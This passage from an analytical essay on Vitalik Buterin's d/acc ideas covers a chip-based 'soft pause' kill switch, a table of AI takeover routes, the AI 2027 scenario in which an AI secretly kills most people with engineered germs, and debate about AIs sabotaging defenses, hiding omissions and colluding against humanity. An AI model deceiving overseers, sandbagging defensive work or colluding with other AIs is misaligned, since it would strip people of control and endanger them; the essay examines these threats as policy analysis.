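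The soft pause needs years of preparation because existing machines don't have the chip. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new machines have the chip, machines with the chip will hold half of the total after one year, 88 percent after three and 94 percent after four. Unless owners scrapped their older machines sooner, governments would have to start more than three years before they needed a 90 percent cut, which means they are already late if superintelligence is three years away.

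Stopping every machine at once also hurts defenders. During the pause, which was meant to give them time, researchers would lose the AI that was helping them design vaccines and repair software. An exception for hospitals would be humane, but if the bodies could exempt hospitals, they could exempt armies too. Buterin's scheme protects against such favoritism by allowing no exceptions, even good ones.

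Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Five years may be too short an estimate. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips is at least 100,000 times as powerful as a laptop, so closing the gap in that time would take at least a tenfold improvement every year. But even if it took ten years, a limit on large machines would eventually fail, and people would need working defenses by then.

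### Is a shared off switch central control?

The soft pause would give three organizations power over nearly all the world's industrial AI, which is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of not depending on central authorities. It fails even the weaker requirement in *d/acc* that safety measures not give such authorities more power.

The three bodies could stop the machines, but couldn't use them to build a superintelligence, read anyone's data or help one country overtake another. They would also have less to gain from threatening a shutdown, because it would hurt their own supporters as much as everyone else. Buterin contrasts this approach with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization.

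If all three signatures are required, an attacker would have to corrupt all three bodies to evade a pause, but would need to disable only one to shut the machines down. If each body had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidents very rare, but it would also let two bodies overrule a third that had good reason to be alarmed.

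Buterin doesn't say who would choose the bodies or how the public could replace them. Their members would also face heavy pressure, since each signature would be worth billions of dollars to AI companies. The scheme is therefore an exception to d/acc, although a much easier one to defend than a single project that builds AI for the whole world. It also works only if governments don't secretly make chips without the lock. Buterin hopes random inspections would catch any that do, but then the plan would need inspectors as another central institution.

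### Routes to a takeover

A pause helps only if people use the time well. In *d/acc*, Buterin lists three ways an AI could take over the world and matches each to one of his domains. The first three rows of the table show his list, and the last two add dangers he omits.

| How AI might take over | Buterin's defense | What might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| It hacks computers | Cyber defense | People give it access willingly |
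| It makes a plague | Biological defense | It uses other weapons, such as tiny drones |
| It persuades people to trust it, or to distrust each other | Information defense | People trust it because it has served them well |
| It commands robot soldiers | None listed | |
| People gradually hand over work and decisions | None listed | |

The list is useful because it gives people specific work to do. Buterin links it to liability, which would give companies a reason to adopt each kind of defense. He mentions that Taiwan has experimented with liability for false advertising, which could encourage better protection against deception.

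Robot soldiers are a surprising omission, since Buterin worries about them in his 2023 essay and physical defense is one of his four domains.

The last row covers a risk that doesn't involve an attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, even if no AI plots against them. A company might put an AI in charge of hiring because it chooses better than the managers do, and a ministry might do the same with its budget. Each decision could be reasonable and still leave people with slightly less influence. Tools that detect lies would not help, because this could happen without anyone lying.

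### The argument over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese companies race each other and a single AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 the AI secretly infects almost everybody with engineered germs, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

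Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario greatly improves the attacker's technology but leaves everyone else's roughly unchanged. In the scenario, medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029, yet a year later people are still helpless against a virus. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

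Buterin estimates that better air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immunity in the airways one and a half times. Together these would reduce it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), enough to stop even measles, in which each case typically infects 12 to 18 people when nobody is immune. The fourfold figure far exceeds what trials in buildings have shown. In the English care home trial, the favorable end of the uncertainty range was a 36 percent cut in infections from filters, or about 1.6-fold. Replacing the fourfold figure with this one gives a total reduction of about sevenfold, which would stop a virus like the original covid strain but not measles. But Buterin is describing what people might achieve with 2030's technology, so today's filters are only a rough guide.

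He makes a similar argument about computer security. In the story, 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI think 2,400 times faster than people. If they can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, superintelligence isn't nearly as powerful as it is in the story. To counter persuasion by AIs, he wants everybody to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what other AIs tell them. It could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the AI doing the persuading. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, because their decisions matter most.

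Buterin thinks these defenses don't have to guarantee victory, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. For them to work, Consensus-1 must not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, be able to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, or dominate information so completely that nobody wants to resist. His argument about biological attacks doesn't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize), though he expects people could defend against both on more equal terms.

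Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong and answered it point by point. He explains that nobody in the story learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal assistant to give the politicians (Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). The leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their rivals, and the cures for cancer and aging come from the same AIs that later attack. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added in the discussion that these AIs could fail to invent a crucial defense or deliberately make a poor one.

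This shows that Buterin's argument implicitly assumes at least one AI near the frontier will be trustworthy. Suppose five leading companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of building a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 83 percent. But Demski points out that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 percent however many companies there are, so decentralization helps little.

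Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, that would be some evidence that the AI was hiding something. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade managers who already trusted the AI. He argued that the AI could do many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it, and that people would disagree about whether the omission was suspicious.

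They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, and wanted several companies within three months of the leader. Davidson thought six months would matter much less, because an attacker would need years to build factories and other infrastructure. The answer depends partly on how much more an AI can achieve in the physical world by being smarter. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same small advantage, defenders with more factories and soldiers could hold out against a smarter opponent. But the defenders may never get to use those factories and soldiers if a smarter AI can find an attack that nobody else has imagined.

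Having many AIs brings another danger. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that several untrustworthy AIs might join forces against humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that people could offer one of them a reward for exposing the others and back the offer with courts and contracts. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer enough. D/acc has no defense designed for this problem, since its usual remedy is to add more independent participants, which only helps if they don't conspire.

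Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, raised a more practical doubt, though he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps up with dangerous AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions appeared. One missing product is weak evidence, but it fits the worry that companies rarely pay for a defense until after somebody gets hurt.

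The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Buterin still favors slowing down superintelligence, and says that reaching it in 30 years would be safer than in ten, and ten safer than three. He wants more alignment research, more openness from AI companies and a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Kokotajlo shares his dislike of a race to build one dominant AI and his concern about hostility to open source. They disagree about Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over stopping attackers. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everybody body armor. He thinks the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones aren't.

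Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, up to about 2035, and predicted that he would struggle to say who builds the protective AI and when. That is a fair test, because *My response to AI 2027* shows that a takeover might be harder than the scenario implies but doesn't describe a sequence of events in which the defenses arrive first.

### Buterin's position in 2026

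In April 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who helped start e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos and runs the chip company Extropic. According to The a16z Show's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and what open source means for who benefits. In 2023 Buterin had presented d/acc as a kind of e/acc. The soft pause makes that harder, because someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible can't accept a switch that stops nearly all of it, even one that applies to everyone equally.

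Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported on 9 November that Buterin also backed slowing the race to build AI data centers. The market was already pushing toward a slowdown. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus 2026) attributes a crash that month, which erased about $3 trillion in value, mainly to doubts about whether AI would earn enough. It cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Public opposition to data centers had also helped the Democrats win the midterm elections.

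A slower build-out would give defenders more time without a treaty or a new international body. But it would slow AI that designs vaccines as well as AI that designs weapons, and companies could keep improving their models on the machines they already have. The slowdown could end as soon as investors recovered their confidence. It would also delay the replacement of old machines with ones that a soft pause could control.

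Buterin's essay of 28 November opposes Plan C, in which careful companies try to stay ahead in the race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also wants to distribute defensive AI tools so that no organization has a decisive advantage. He objects that the big laboratories' plans for sharing AI's profits focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. He suggests that employees who think their laboratory's work is too dangerous resign and explain why in public, move to work that purely benefits society, or leave the field quietly.

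Buterin's most novel proposal is a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights among several countries so that no single organization held them all. According to EconoTimes, he combines this with cryptographic checks and international oversight, while still supporting public access to AI models. Open weights and split weights make more sense as rules for different models, because publishing a model's weights lets anyone copy it, which splitting them would prevent. Buterin ends the essay by asking what he would do if he took superintelligence more seriously and were more worried about open weights, and the sandbox suits that case.

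One way to build it would be to put different layers of the model in different countries, so that every answer had to pass through all the countries. Cryptographic checks could let each country confirm that the others were running the agreed model without seeing their parts of it. The model would be slow, because a signal would have to go around all the countries for each word. If the layers were in three places joined by a 20,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, each trip would take at least a tenth of a second, so the model could produce at most about ten words a second in any one conversation, although it could hold many conversations at once.

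Any participating country could stop the model by disconnecting its part, which is a better safeguard than trusting one company to stop it. This wouldn't make the model trustworthy, and the people who spoke to it would still need protection from persuasion. The arrangement also wouldn't restrain a rival that kept a complete model in one building and ran it much faster. Countries would join the sandbox only if they expected their competitors to join, so it would need a treaty with inspections, and probably something like the soft pause to enforce the treaty.
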